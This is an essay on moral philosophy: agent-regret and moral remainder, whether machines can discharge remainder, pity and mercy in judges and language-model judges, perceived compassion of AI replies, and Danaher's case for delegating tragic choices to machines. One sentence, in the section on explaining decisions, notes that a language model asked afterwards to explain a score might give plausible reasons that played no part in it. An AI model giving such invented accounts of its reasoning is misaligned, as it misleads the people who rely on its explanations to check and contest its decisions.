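In *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, Wojtowicz argues that a person can feel agent-regret without regretting the result. He imagines a rifleman in a firing squad who believes that the convict deserved to die, yet regrets being the one who killed him. Some real firing squads gave one member a blank cartridge, so that each could believe he had not fired a fatal shot. The practice would make no sense if the members regretted only the convict's death.

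Agent-regret can follow a deliberate choice like Agamemnon's as well as an accident like the driver's. Williams pointed out that a person who regrets such a choice wishes that things had been otherwise, but need not wish that she had acted otherwise. Jim can wish that he had never come to the town and still think that he was right to shoot.

Philosophers dispute whether agent-regret is rational. The driver and the bystander may have the same beliefs about the accident, including the belief that nobody was to blame, and only luck put one of them behind the wheel. It seems paradoxical that the driver should reproach himself if nobody else should reproach him. Williams replied that any idea of rationality that ruled out such feelings would be "an insane concept of rationality".

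Sussman shows that someone can think agent-regret is irrational and still think the driver shouldn't shrug off the accident. People judge themselves leniently, so a decent driver will suspect that he may have been at fault even if he can't see how. Failing to apologise when he should would also be much worse than apologising when he doesn't need to. The parents may also blame him at first, and it would be cruel to correct them then. These reasons support acting contritely for a while, and they explain why his friends will later try to persuade him that it was not his fault.

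Several philosophers go further and think that agent-regret always includes some suspicion of fault. Wojtowicz disagrees, since the driver may quickly satisfy himself that he drove safely and still feel differently from a bystander. Rüdiger Bittner rejects regret more generally, arguing that people can admit what they did without still identifying with the person who did it. *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* responds by asking how you would feel if someone who had badly injured you said he had moved on and regretted nothing.

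Sussman ultimately defends agent-regret, but not for Williams's reasons. He argues that the driver was an innocent threat to the child as the lorry approached. Another motorist could have rammed the lorry to stop it, even though the driver had done nothing to deserve this. Bad luck had made the driver and the child's family enemies. After the accident, they need a way to acknowledge together that they are no longer enemies, and they borrow the ritual of apology because no ritual exists for this purpose.

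This account suits Agamemnon, who was a threat to Iphigenia. It fits less well when a doctor gives the last ventilator to someone else, because she fails to rescue a patient but does not endanger him. Sussman suggests that a doctor who rightly neglects one patient to treat several others may owe that patient an explanation, a hearing for his complaints and extra help in future, though none of this need express contrition.

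### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and they can accept nearly everything people say about how the driver and the doctor should behave. On their view, as Danaher describes it, the doctor's duty to save one patient outweighs her duty to save the other, for example because treatment would give the first patient more years of healthy life. After she has done the best she can, no unmet duty remains. But it may be good that she feels as if one does. A doctor who felt nothing when a patient died might take less care with the next, and people who could kill without distress when they calculated that it would bring the best results might start to make mistakes in that calculation.

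Moral psychology gives this reply some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories on which guilt is an automatic response that probably evolved because it promotes social harmony. People would then tend to feel guilty whenever they break an ordinary moral rule, even with good reason. This explains why the doctor feels guilty, but does not show that her feeling is mistaken. Fear presumably also evolved because it was useful, and some of the things people fear are dangerous.

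The two views differ over who should benefit from the doctor's regret. Suppose she has a free hour after her shift and could spend it with the daughter of the patient who died, or with a stranger on another ward who needs company slightly more. If remainder is only a useful feeling, she should spend the hour where it does the most good, which is with the stranger. If she owes the daughter an explanation, the daughter has a claim on that hour that the stranger lacks.

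A consequentialist can answer that hospitals work better if doctors reliably talk to bereaved families. That is probably true, so both views will usually recommend the same thing. But this answer makes the daughter's claim depend on what is good for hospitals, which seems to misdescribe it. It would similarly misdescribe your broken promise to say that you should apologise to your friend because apologies sustain the practice of promising. The case for a real debt is strongest where a particular person held a claim, and weaker for the lorry driver, who broke no duty.

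### Regret in machine learning

In machine learning, "regret" is a quantity that engineers try to make small. The standard example is the bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines. A program repeatedly chooses between several arms without knowing how much each pays on average. Its regret is the total shortfall from always choosing the best arm:

regret = (number of pulls × average payout of the best arm) − (sum of the average payouts of the arms it pulled)

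Suppose one arm gives an average reward of 0.6 and the other 0.5. A program makes 100 pulls and uses the worse arm for 20 of them. Its expected total is 80 × 0.6 plus 20 × 0.5, which is 58, while the better arm alone would have given 60. Its regret is the difference, 2, or 0.1 for each pull of the worse arm. A program usually needs to try each arm to find out which is better, but if it always pulled the better arm, its regret would be zero.

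The regret would be zero even if the better arm happened to pay nothing all day, because this definition compares averages and ignores luck. Similarly, the lorry driver could not have made a better decision, so his regret in this sense is zero, though his agent-regret may last for years. Human regret comes closest to the engineers' quantity in decision theory. *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* notes that some writers in that field define regret as coming to believe that an earlier decision was an error of judgement, but it maintains that ordinary regret is also painful, and that the thought without the pain would not be regret.

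Moral remainder remains even after the best choice, so distance from that choice cannot measure it. The shortfall on each objective might seem a better measure. In the earlier example, option A (8, 3) beats option B (4, 6) when the two objectives have equal weight, so choosing A gives zero regret. But A still falls short of B by 3 points on the second objective, and a program can easily report that shortfall along with its choice.

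The program would also report a shortfall for the traveller who prefers Lisbon to Barcelona and misses out on some architecture, even though she owes nobody anything. A loss of 3 points might represent a less comfortable ride or a broken promise, so to find a remainder, the program would need information about whose interests the second objective represents and whether those people had a claim.

### What a machine could do about it

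A machine could respond to a remainder in at least four ways: by recording the claim it overrode, explaining the decision, apologising and compensating. Recording is the simplest. The machine could store who held the claim, what it was and what outweighed it. It would also need to distinguish outweighed claims from cancelled ones. For example, it would delete your promise to a friend from the record if he rang to say that he couldn't come either.

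Such a record could change later decisions. Sussman considers the idea that if someone repeatedly and justifiably neglects Bob to help people in greater need, Bob's claim to be helped next time gets stronger. A program that schedules home visits could add a point to a request each time the request is passed over. If Bob's request starts at 6 and there is always a new one at 7, his will tie for first after being passed over once and lead after being passed over twice. Sussman treats this as fairness over time, not as compensation for a wrong. This kind of fairness does not depend on who keeps the count, so a machine can do everything it requires.

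A program can also do much of the explaining. The doctor may owe the neglected patient an account of why his needs were less pressing, and some assurance that she gave him equal respect. A program could report the facts it used and show that it applied the same rule to everyone. The report would have to come from the actual calculation, since a language model asked afterwards to explain a score might give plausible reasons that played no part in it. A program can also receive complaints at any hour without taking offence. But listening to a complaint includes being open to changing one's mind, and a program can offer this only if it can reopen the case or pass it to someone who can.

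Apology is more difficult. A bystander at the accident can judge that the driver should make amends, but cannot make them for him. Sussman says that the driver not only makes this judgement but also takes on the obligation and starts to act on it. A machine can identify that an apology is due and print one, but this might only be the bystander's judgement written in the first person. Sussman also notes that if he insulted a student, an official statement from the head of his department would not satisfy his need to apologise. By the same reasoning, a message from a hospital's software cannot replace an apology owed by one of the hospital's doctors. It can convey an apology from the hospital if the people in charge have decided to make one.

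A machine normally owns nothing, so any money it pays comes from its operator or an insurer. To the family, the money is worth the same whoever sends it. Williams's driver, though, would feel that he had to make amends himself and that a common fund could not do it for him. Danaher likewise lists having no one to compensate the victim and having no one to blame as separate problems. Some losses are also beyond compensation. The philosopher Lisa Tessman thinks that violating certain moral requirements causes a loss that no benefit can make up for. If she is right, people cannot fully discharge the remainder in these cases either, and it would be unfair to count that failure against machines alone.

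Whether the four responses together are enough to settle the remainder depends on what the remainder is. For a consequentialist, a machine that kept good records, explained itself, improved later decisions and arranged payment might serve every useful purpose of regret without the distress. If the remainder is something owed to a particular person, a machine can provide the parts that do not depend on who provides them, such as information, money and a better place in the queue.

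Fives explains that, for Williams, guilt can direct people towards those they have wronged, who may demand reparation, but guilt alone cannot rebuild the self that wronged them. Williams thought people need shame for that, because shame concerns who they are and how they can go on living with others. Jim has to rebuild himself in this way after he shoots. A machine that could update its records and carry on would have no such task, unless it had the kind of self that Haugeland and Véliz deny it has.

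If they are right, the machine has no remainder of its own to discharge, just as a storm has none when it drowns a sailor. The patient's claim was on the hospital and its staff, and it still holds when they use software to decide between patients. The staff can use the machine's record to see whose claim they failed to meet and why, which busy people might otherwise forget, but one of them still has to read it, meet the daughter and answer for the choice.

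## Pity and mercy in judgement

Unlike regret, pity can come before a decision and change it. A judge who pities a defendant may sentence him to less than the maximum prison term. Some philosophers think that anyone who cannot feel pity would sometimes judge badly, and that machines cannot feel it. Others, including the Roman philosopher Seneca, have thought that judges do better without pity.

### What pity involves

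In his *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defines pity as pain at the sight of a serious evil that strikes someone who does not deserve it, and that we might expect to strike us or a friend soon. The last condition excludes people who have lost everything, because they think nothing worse can happen to them, and people who believe they are too fortunate for anything bad to happen to them. The old and the educated feel pity easily, as do people with living parents, a wife or children, since misfortune can reach them through their families.

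Pity also requires some distance. Aristotle repeats a story about Amasis, a king of Egypt, who did not weep when he saw his son being led to his death, but wept when he saw a friend begging. The friend's poverty was pitiful, but the son's death was terrible rather than pitiful because the son was so close to the king.

In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Nussbaum keeps much of Aristotle's account of pity but calls the emotion compassion, partly because "pity" now suggests looking down on someone. In her view, people who feel compassion judge that the suffering is serious and undeserved, and that the sufferer's welfare matters to their own aims. They need not be vulnerable to the same misfortune. Imagining themselves in the sufferer's place usually helps them see how bad the situation is, but a god whom nothing could hurt might still see that and care.

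Suppose a man enters the United States on a forged visa to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant, and a judge has to sentence him. She empathises with him if she imagines his fear or comes to share it. She pities him if it pains her that he is in this position through no fault of his own. She has compassion for him, as modern psychology usually uses the word, if she is concerned about his suffering and wants to help, whether or not she shares his feelings. She shows him mercy if she punishes him less harshly than she is entitled to.

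Empathy, pity and mercy can occur separately. A con artist may empathise with a lonely widow, without pitying her, to work out what lie she will believe. If he is later imprisoned, his cellmate may pity him but cannot show him mercy, because the cellmate has no power over the sentence.

### The argument from pity

The argument against machine judges has three premises:

1. Some judgements are good only if the person making them can feel pity.
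2. Only someone who can suffer can feel pity.
3. Machines cannot suffer.

It follows that machines cannot make some judgements well. The third premise depends on whether machines can feel anything, which functionalists and writers such as Véliz dispute.

Aristotle's definition of pity requires only that the evil might strike us *or a friend*, so it supports the second premise less than it seems to. A being that nothing could hurt might still feel pity if it had friends who could suffer. There is some evidence that such ties affect judges. In a study that National Affairs summarised in *Tipping the scales*, US appeals judges with daughters voted in a more feminist way on gender issues than judges with the same number of children but only sons. But a daughter can have this effect only on a judge who cares about her. The second premise is more plausible if it says that pity requires caring about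 others. A robot that could be damaged would then be no closer to pity than a sturdy one unless it also cared what happened to people.

Nussbaum gives the best-known defence of something like the first premise in her essay *Equity and Mercy* (1993). She contrasts strict retribution, which sets a matching penalty for each offence whoever committed it, with Aristotle's idea of equity. Aristotle thought laws have to be general and so sometimes get a particular case wrong. He compared equity to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit a stone. Nussbaum wants a judge to follow an offender's life as a reader follows a character in a novel. A reader who sees how poverty, fear or a violent childhood led to what a character did can still condemn it, but is less inclined to punish it harshly.

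American law requires something similar when a defendant's life is at stake. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder, partly because it left no room for "compassionate or mitigating factors".

Basing mercy on pity is difficult because we pity people for suffering they don't deserve, and a guilty person presumably deserves some punishment. Nussbaum's approach suggests that the judge can pity the offender for what happened to him before the crime, since he did not deserve to be beaten as a child. The judge must still decide whether this should shorten his sentence. Many people who were beaten as children never hurt anyone, and the judge may also pity the victim.

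Pity could improve the judge's decision by helping her notice what matters or by moving her to act on it. Justice William Brennan of the US Supreme Court credited one of his most famous opinions, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), to empathy with people who might wrongly lose their welfare benefits (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, *Heart Versus Head*, 2015). The ruling gave recipients a right to a hearing before officials cut off their payments.

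A machine may be able to do both without pity. A language model can search case files and report that the defendant grew up in an orphanage, and designers can make its recommendation depend on such facts. The first premise is therefore hard to defend if good judgement only requires the right result. It is more plausible if the offender is also owed a judge who cares what happens to him.

### Mercy without pity

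Seneca wrote *On Mercy* in the mid-first century for the young emperor Nero. He praised mercy as restraint by someone who has the power to punish, but called pity a fault of weak minds that give way at the sight of others' suffering. He argued that pity responds to a person's plight and ignores what caused it, so the tears of the worst criminals can arouse it. Seneca's wise man will pull a shipwrecked sailor from the water and shelter an exile, but he will do so calmly. As a Stoic, Seneca believed that distress clouds the mind and makes it worse at working out how to help.

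Seneca's main example is the emperor Augustus, who discovered that a nobleman, Cinna, was plotting to kill him. Augustus's wife, Livia, advised him to imitate doctors, who try the opposite treatment when the usual one fails. Executing conspirators had not stopped the conspiracies, she argued, so he should try mercy. She added that Cinna could no longer threaten Augustus's life, but sparing him could help the emperor's reputation. Augustus pardoned Cinna and later made him consul, and Seneca reports that nobody plotted against the emperor again.

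A machine could reach Augustus's decision to pardon Cinna by Livia's reasoning. If executing a conspirator leaves a 20 per cent chance of another plot and pardoning him leaves a 10 per cent chance, a program that minimises the chance of another plot will pardon him. Many people would hesitate to call this mercy, because the program would have Cinna killed if the two figures were reversed.

Seneca's wise man is different, because he wants to help the sailor. He has the concern that is part of pity, but not the pain. Seneca's view therefore counts against the claim that a good judge must feel pity, but it does not show that a good judge can be indifferent. A machine that feels nothing is calm, as Seneca wanted, but it may lack the concern that he took for granted.

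### Visible victims

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a modern version of Seneca's case in *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares empathy to a spotlight, which picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He cites an experiment, published in 1995, in which Daniel Batson and colleagues told people about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment, and offered them the chance to move her ahead of other children. A third of those asked to stay objective moved her up. About three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt did so, even though this meant that children with a stronger claim would wait longer.

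Bloom objects to sharing other people's feelings but not to caring about them, and recommends what he calls rational compassion. But Aristotle's description of pity suggests that pity has the same fault as sharing feelings. He says that we pity people who resemble us in age, character, social standing or birth, and that speakers arouse pity by using gestures, tone and dress to make suffering seem close. A defendant with a skilled lawyer and a weeping family in court may therefore get more pity than one who sits alone and speaks through an interpreter.

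*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five language models for two biases. The models were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which someone's prestige makes everything about them seem better, but more prone to regard victims as more moral than others. A model could learn this tendency to favour victims from human writing without sharing the feelings behind it.

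### Soldiers who would not shoot

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to fire. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw a man run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but he did not shoot this man, who was "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself". In the First World War, Robert Graves saw a German soldier taking a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who killed the German.

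The laws of war did not protect either man. They forbid attacks on a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, but not on one who is washing or running for cover. Orwell's reaction closely fits Aristotle's account of pity, since any soldier might be caught holding up his trousers. An autonomous weapon has no similar vulnerability of its own to recognise in the man.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin emphasises that robots also lack rage and the desire for revenge. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that they could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they would not shoot out of such emotions. They would also have no need to protect themselves, so they could hold their fire until they were sure that someone was an enemy. Arkin cited a survey of American troops in Iraq in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per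 cent of marines agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated non-combatants.

Walzer's stories concern lawful killings that soldiers chose not to carry out, while Arkin's figures bear on unlawful killings. A robot that obeyed the laws of war perfectly would never massacre a village, but it would shoot both the bather and the man holding up his trousers. Whether an army of such robots would kill fewer people than human soldiers depends on how often rage leads soldiers to kill unlawfully and how often pity stops them from killing lawfully. Neither rate can be estimated from a handful of memoirs or a survey of attitudes.

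Designers could also tell the robot to spare enemies who are undressed or unarmed. It would then have spared Orwell's man, and also the German whom Graves pitied but did not save. But once the enemy learned of the rule, its soldiers could undress to cross open ground safely, whereas Orwell could spare one man without promising to spare the next.

### How sympathy affects judges

Wistrich and colleagues tested whether judges put sympathy aside when they interpret the law. They gave 508 American judges a case about a Peruvian who had pasted a forged visa into his genuine passport. Half the judges read that he was a father trying to pay for his daughter's liver transplant. The other half read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen from it. The judges had to decide whether pasting in the visa counted as forging an identification document. Of those who gave a ruling,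 44 per cent ruled against the father and 60 per cent against the man hired by the cartel.

The federal judges in the group also chose a sentence. Under the guidelines the range was 0 to 6 months if the act was not forgery and 6 to 12 months if it was:

| Ruling | Average sentence for the father | Average sentence for the cartel's man |
|---|---|---|
| Not forgery | 2.9 months | 5.3 months |
| Forgery | 5.2 months | 7.9 months |

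The sentences are easier to defend than the rulings. A judge choosing within a range may reasonably consider why the man came and how dangerous he is. But his reasons for coming don't affect whether a visa in a passport is a forged document. Seven of the judges who ruled that the father had committed forgery sentenced him to less than the six-month minimum. They at least showed leniency openly, without changing the meaning of "forgery" for him.

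Bending a rule for one person can also change it for others. *Emotional Influences on Judges*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes further experiments by the three researchers. In one, judges were more likely to strike down a jail's policy of strip-searching every new inmate when the challenger was a student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime, although the ruling would cover all inmates. In another, Minnesota judges awarded 50 per cent more in punitive damages against a polluting company from Wisconsin than against one from Minnesota. The second result looks more like favouritism towards one's own group than pity, and the researchers fear that sympathy may also bring biases about race and gender into judges' decisions.

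In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) compared the effect of sympathy with that of precedent, the earlier rulings that courts are expected to follow. They gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. Each judge read one of four versions, which varied the direction of a weak precedent and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than sympathy. The rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 per cent. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and legal policy but never mentioned what the defendant was like.

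*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students followed the law and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the reverse. The judges were spread over four versions, with fewer than eight on average reading each one, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Larger experiments give a mixed picture. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, tested 299 judges from seven countries on an international criminal appeal. They again found barely any effect of precedent, and estimated that it was smaller than the effect of irrelevant facts about the defendant. But Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions. A car accident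 may arouse weaker feelings than a war crime, but it would still be wrong to assume that sympathy always influences judges.

### The same appeal with GPT-4o

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, the model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. Posner and Saran then tried to make it behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary drafted by the language model Claude and edited by Posner and Saran, describes two of these attempts. One prompt asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and another told it to consider sympathy. It still followed the precedent, and when it acknowledged sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

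The summary suggests that GPT-4o lacks the wisdom experienced judges use when a strict reading of the law would be unjust. The Washington Post's article on the experiment allowed for another reading, that the judges were simply fallible. The design favours the second reading, because Spamann and Klöhn chose facts about the defendant that had no legal bearing on the appeal. A judge who gave them weight was not exercising the kind of mercy Nussbaum defends. Judges who thought mercy justified their rulings could also have said so in their reasons, but none did.

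A fairer test of mercy would have the model sentence a defendant, varying both facts that the law lets a judge consider, such as a violent childhood, and facts that it doesn't, such as good looks. A merciful judge would respond only to the first kind. GPT-4o ignored one set of irrelevant facts, but that doesn't show it would ignore relevant ones.

In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the pattern held in further experiments. Asked which state's or country's law applied to a case, models followed the rules consistently and without error, while judges disagreed and sometimes made mistakes. Posner attributes this to models learning from published opinions, which contain the "official story" of how judges decide. This fits Spamann and Klöhn's finding that sympathy affected the rulings but not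 the written reasons, since a model trained on those reasons would learn that sympathy plays no part.

Newer models behave differently when they act as jurors. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 500 invented criminal cases. In one case, a woman killed her partner with a kitchen knife during a fight, after weeks of threats. Each model played twelve jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and gave verdicts with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Wu scored the verdicts from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crime.

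The statement left between 68 and 86 per cent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. On average it made verdicts milder for five models and harsher for the other 15. Gemini 3 Flash softened 15 per cent of its verdicts and hardened 5 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 softened 8 per cent and hardened 14 per cent. The jurors' backgrounds had a larger effect. Much as Aristotle would have predicted, jurors tended to be lenient towards defendants like themselves and harsh towards those with opposite backgrounds.

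The study shows that whether sympathy affects a model's verdict depends on the role the model has been given, so GPT-4o's strictness is not a fixed property of language models. It does not show that the models felt pity for some defendants and not others. They were imitating people whose profiles included their politics, and people are known to favour defendants who resemble them. The harsher verdicts do not show a lack of pity either. A defendant who says that she reacted in terror has also admitted to the stabbing, and Wu suggests that jurors may treat an emotional appeal as evidence of guilt or inconsistency.

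### Whether a rule can be merciful

Suppose a legislature orders courts to cut a sentence by a quarter if the defendant is the only carer of a seriously ill child. A program could apply this rule without error, and a father facing six months would get home six weeks earlier whether or not anyone pitied him.

But once the rule exists, the father is entitled to the reduction, so a court clerk who applies it correctly is not showing mercy. If anyone has shown mercy, it is the legislators who decided to punish such parents less than they could have. The program carries out their decision, like a prison officer unlocking cells after an amnesty.

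The rule will also miss people, such as a man who looks after a sick neighbour. If the legislature adds neighbours, the rule will miss someone else. Seneca thought that a merciful judge is free to decide by what is fair and good, not by a legal formula. This is a serious objection to a fixed list of reductions, but a weaker one to a language model, which can read about the neighbour and recommend a shorter sentence even though no rule mentions neighbours.

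Because of that flexibility, two men with the same story might get different sentences if their lawyers worded it differently, and lawyers would soon learn which wording worked. Human leniency can be arbitrary too. According to Psyche's *A lawyer's view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom*, the defendant's appearance, the weather and even unexpected sports events might influence how courts decide cases. A program could easily ignore the weather, and few people would think that made it less merciful.

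The model's recommendation may itself be merciful if mercy requires only leniency for a good reason. If the leniency has to come from concern for the offender, as Seneca and Nussbaum both assume, a model that cares about nobody cannot show mercy. Mercy also means giving up some of the punishment one is entitled to impose, and a program that only advises a court is not entitled to impose any, whether or not it cares about the offender. The judge who accepts its advice can be merciful, and for reasons she would not have noticed by herself.

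### Compassionate replies

People often judge how compassionate others are by what they say, and language models are good at saying compassionate things. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments with 556 participants. They wrote ten short descriptions of good and bad experiences and collected replies from GPT-4 and people. Participants compared a human reply with an AI reply and rated each one on a five-point scale for how well it reflected the writer's feelings, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was.

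In the first experiment, the human replies came from five people the researchers selected from ten for the compassion of their writing. The AI replies averaged 4.08 and the human replies 3.50. The third experiment used replies from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line, which averaged 3.47, while the AI replies averaged 4.08. Telling participants who had written each reply reduced the AI's lead over the volunteers from 0.83 points to 0.38. In the fourth experiment, where every reply carried a label, participants also rated the AI replies as more understanding, validating and caring.

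These participants were reading replies to other people's troubles, and the people who receive such replies may react differently. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which AI replies made recipients feel more heard than human replies did, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. When the replies were accurately labelled, recipients felt equally heard with either kind.

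Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional experience and received a reply written by an AI, which the researchers labelled as coming from either a person or an AI to isolate the effect of the label. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. The difference was larger for replies that expressed shared feeling or care than for those that mainly showed understanding. The two papers are compatible, because an AI's better wording can outweigh the disadvantage of being labelled as AI.

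The label lowers the ratings even though the words are the same, so people seem to value something besides the words. They may want someone to have spent time on them, or to have been moved by what they wrote. In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, 26 of 36 participants (patients and people supporting them) presumed that only humans can have empathy. That belief could be mistaken, and the ratings cannot test it. Ratings of how caring a reply seems are poor evidence of whether its writer cared, because a label can change them while the reply stays the same.

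A score for a written reply can't show whether the writer, human or machine, felt pity. Aristotle's definition of pity requires pain at someone's suffering, and a crisis volunteer at the end of a long shift may write a kind reply while feeling nothing. Another may be close to tears and write a clumsy one.

Kind words do not guarantee a lenient decision either. A program that rejects asylum claims could write letters that readers find more compassionate than any official's, yet give the applicants' suffering no weight in deciding whether they may stay.

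## Handing tragic choices to machines to spare people

Danaher thinks a machine's inability to suffer can be an advantage, though philosophers who argue against machine judges usually treat it as a defect. He accepts that some choices leave a moral remainder whatever people do, and he argues that this is a reason to hand some of them to machines, because making such choices places a heavy burden on people that present-day machines don't bear.

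### Why tragic choices are common

Danaher defines a tragic choice as a conflict between obligations or values that no decision can reconcile. One of them has to give way, which leaves what he calls a moral "taint" on the decision. He thinks such conflicts are part of everyday life, and takes two explanations for this from Lisa Tessman.

A gain may not make up for a loss, for two reasons. The first is that values are plural. If freedom, security and health have no common scale, more of one does not cancel the loss of another. A city that puts cameras on every street may become safer, but that doesn't give anyone back their privacy. The second is that each person is unique and equally valuable. Someone who owes you £10 can pay with any £10 note, but a doctor who fails one patient does not fulfil her duty to him by saving another.

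Some philosophers reject both claims. Danaher replies that it may be enough if the claims seem true to people, or if people are unsure about them. A health minister who cannot tell whether cancer drugs or mental health care should come first will keep wondering after she decides. This reply makes his argument easier to accept but also changes it, because the minister's doubts show that the choice is a burden to her without showing that anyone still has a claim against her.

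### Three ways of coping

People who face a tragic choice can convince themselves that it isn't one. Danaher calls this illusionism, and his examples include people who say they care about the climate and then take international flights. Illusionism keeps people cheerful and helps them decide. But it depends on ignoring the truth, and it may stop working if the conflict keeps returning.

People can also delegate tragic choices. Joseph Raz thought that legal authorities exist largely for this purpose. Suppose two farmers agree to divide a field fairly but disagree about what is fair. An arbitrator who told them to divide it fairly would be useless, because they need her to do the reasoning for them. Delegation can move the burden to someone better able to bear it, but doesn't remove it. Danaher mentions Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic posts so that users don't have to.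 People who delegate too readily may also lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

The remaining strategy is to decide and live with the consequences, which Danaher calls responsibilisation. It develops moral character, and many people would consider it the most admirable of the three. It also exposes the decision-maker to guilt and unfair blame. Every option in a tragic choice sacrifices something, so a critic can always point to what the decision-maker gave up. New technology can make the unfair blame worse. Danaher cites the researcher M. C. Elish, who described "moral crumple zones", in which the users of a self-driving system are blamed for accidents although they had no say in its design.

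### A delegate that does not suffer

If a doctor who lies awake over her triage decisions passes them to a colleague, the colleague may lie awake instead. A program could make the decisions without anyone losing sleep, but the doctor gains this relief only if other people do not hold her responsible for each one. Danaher concludes that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap, which occurs when a machine causes a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

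He reports that experts advising the European Commission on driverless vehicles distinguished five such gaps. He does not apply his argument to each gap separately, but it does not require all five to stay open:

| Gap | Who is missing | Does sparing people require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Someone to explain the harm in public | No, because explaining is not the same as accepting blame |
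| Culpability | Someone to blame | Yes |
| Compensation | Someone to pay | No, because an insurance fund can pay |
| Obligation | Someone with a duty to make the machine avoid harm | No, because someone still has to test it |
| Virtue | Someone willing to take responsibility for what the machine does | Yes for single decisions, but not for the system as a whole |

Danaher proposes insurance funds for serious, unexpected harm. He also says that people should delegate only when they are confident that the machine is reliable and takes account of the moral trade-offs. Meeting that condition requires someone to check the machine. He limits his argument to tragic choices and to machines that feel no distress.

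His example of content moderators has persuaded at least one sceptic, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, that leaving an accountability gap open can be worthwhile. Crootof, who has argued for closing such gaps, reviewed his paper for Jotwell in *The Argument for Not Closing Accountability Gaps* (2022). She extended the example to drone operators and people who review police body-camera footage, though she expects to go on arguing for closing gaps. But moderators suffer largely because of what they have to look at. A program that removed obvious cruelty would spare them even if none of the decisions were tragic, so the example is weak evidence about the burden of choosing.

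### Whether there is a gap to welcome

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that standard theories hold people responsible only if they meet most of four conditions: they caused the outcome, intended it, had control over it and knew what they were doing. Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over machines that learn from experience to be responsible for what the machines do, and that the machines are not responsible either.

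Other philosophers deny that this leaves a responsibility gap. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there is an abundance of responsibility. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) call the usual focus on knowledge and control a red herring, because people also have limited insight into their own behaviour and limited control over it. If we can hold people responsible despite those limits, a machine's opacity does not by itself excuse its owners.

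Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute. On one view, people are responsible because of facts about them, such as their control over an outcome, and blame is correct only if it matches those facts. On another, from the philosopher Peter Strawson, our practices of blaming and resenting determine who is responsible. The dispute matters for Danaher because he wants people to stop expecting someone to answer for tragic outcomes. On Strawson's view, a society might create a responsibility gap by changing its practices. On the first view, a hospital that controlled its software would still be responsible even if everyone agreed to stop blaming it.

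### Four criticisms

Danaher answers four criticisms. One is that lotteries can already spare people these choices without AI. If a life raft can hold only two of three sailors, they can draw lots. Danaher agrees that lotteries suit some cases, and notes that computers can run large ones. But few people would want a lottery to divide a health budget between hospitals, where the options are not evenly balanced and there are many facts to consider. For choices like that, he wants a delegate that weighs reasons.

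Another criticism is that whoever delegates a choice remains responsible for it. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegating a decision takes away none of the delegator's responsibility. If a hospital's managers would be responsible for a bad budget they drew up themselves, it is hard to see why they should escape by asking a machine to draw it up. Danaher gives three replies:

1. A decision to delegate can be blameless even if the resulting choice is not.
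2. Anyone who understands that the choice was tragic should be slow to blame the managers for delegating it.
3. Perhaps nobody should have been responsible for the outcome even if the managers had decided for themselves.

Danaher supports the first reply by comparing the machine to Raz's arbitrator, whose ruling is separate from the farmers' decision to consult her. But the farmers can step back partly because she answers for her ruling. They could demand her reasons, and could complain if she turned out to be one farmer's cousin. A machine cannot answer for its decisions, so the comparison is weakest on the point Danaher most needs it to support, that people can step back from a choice they hand over.

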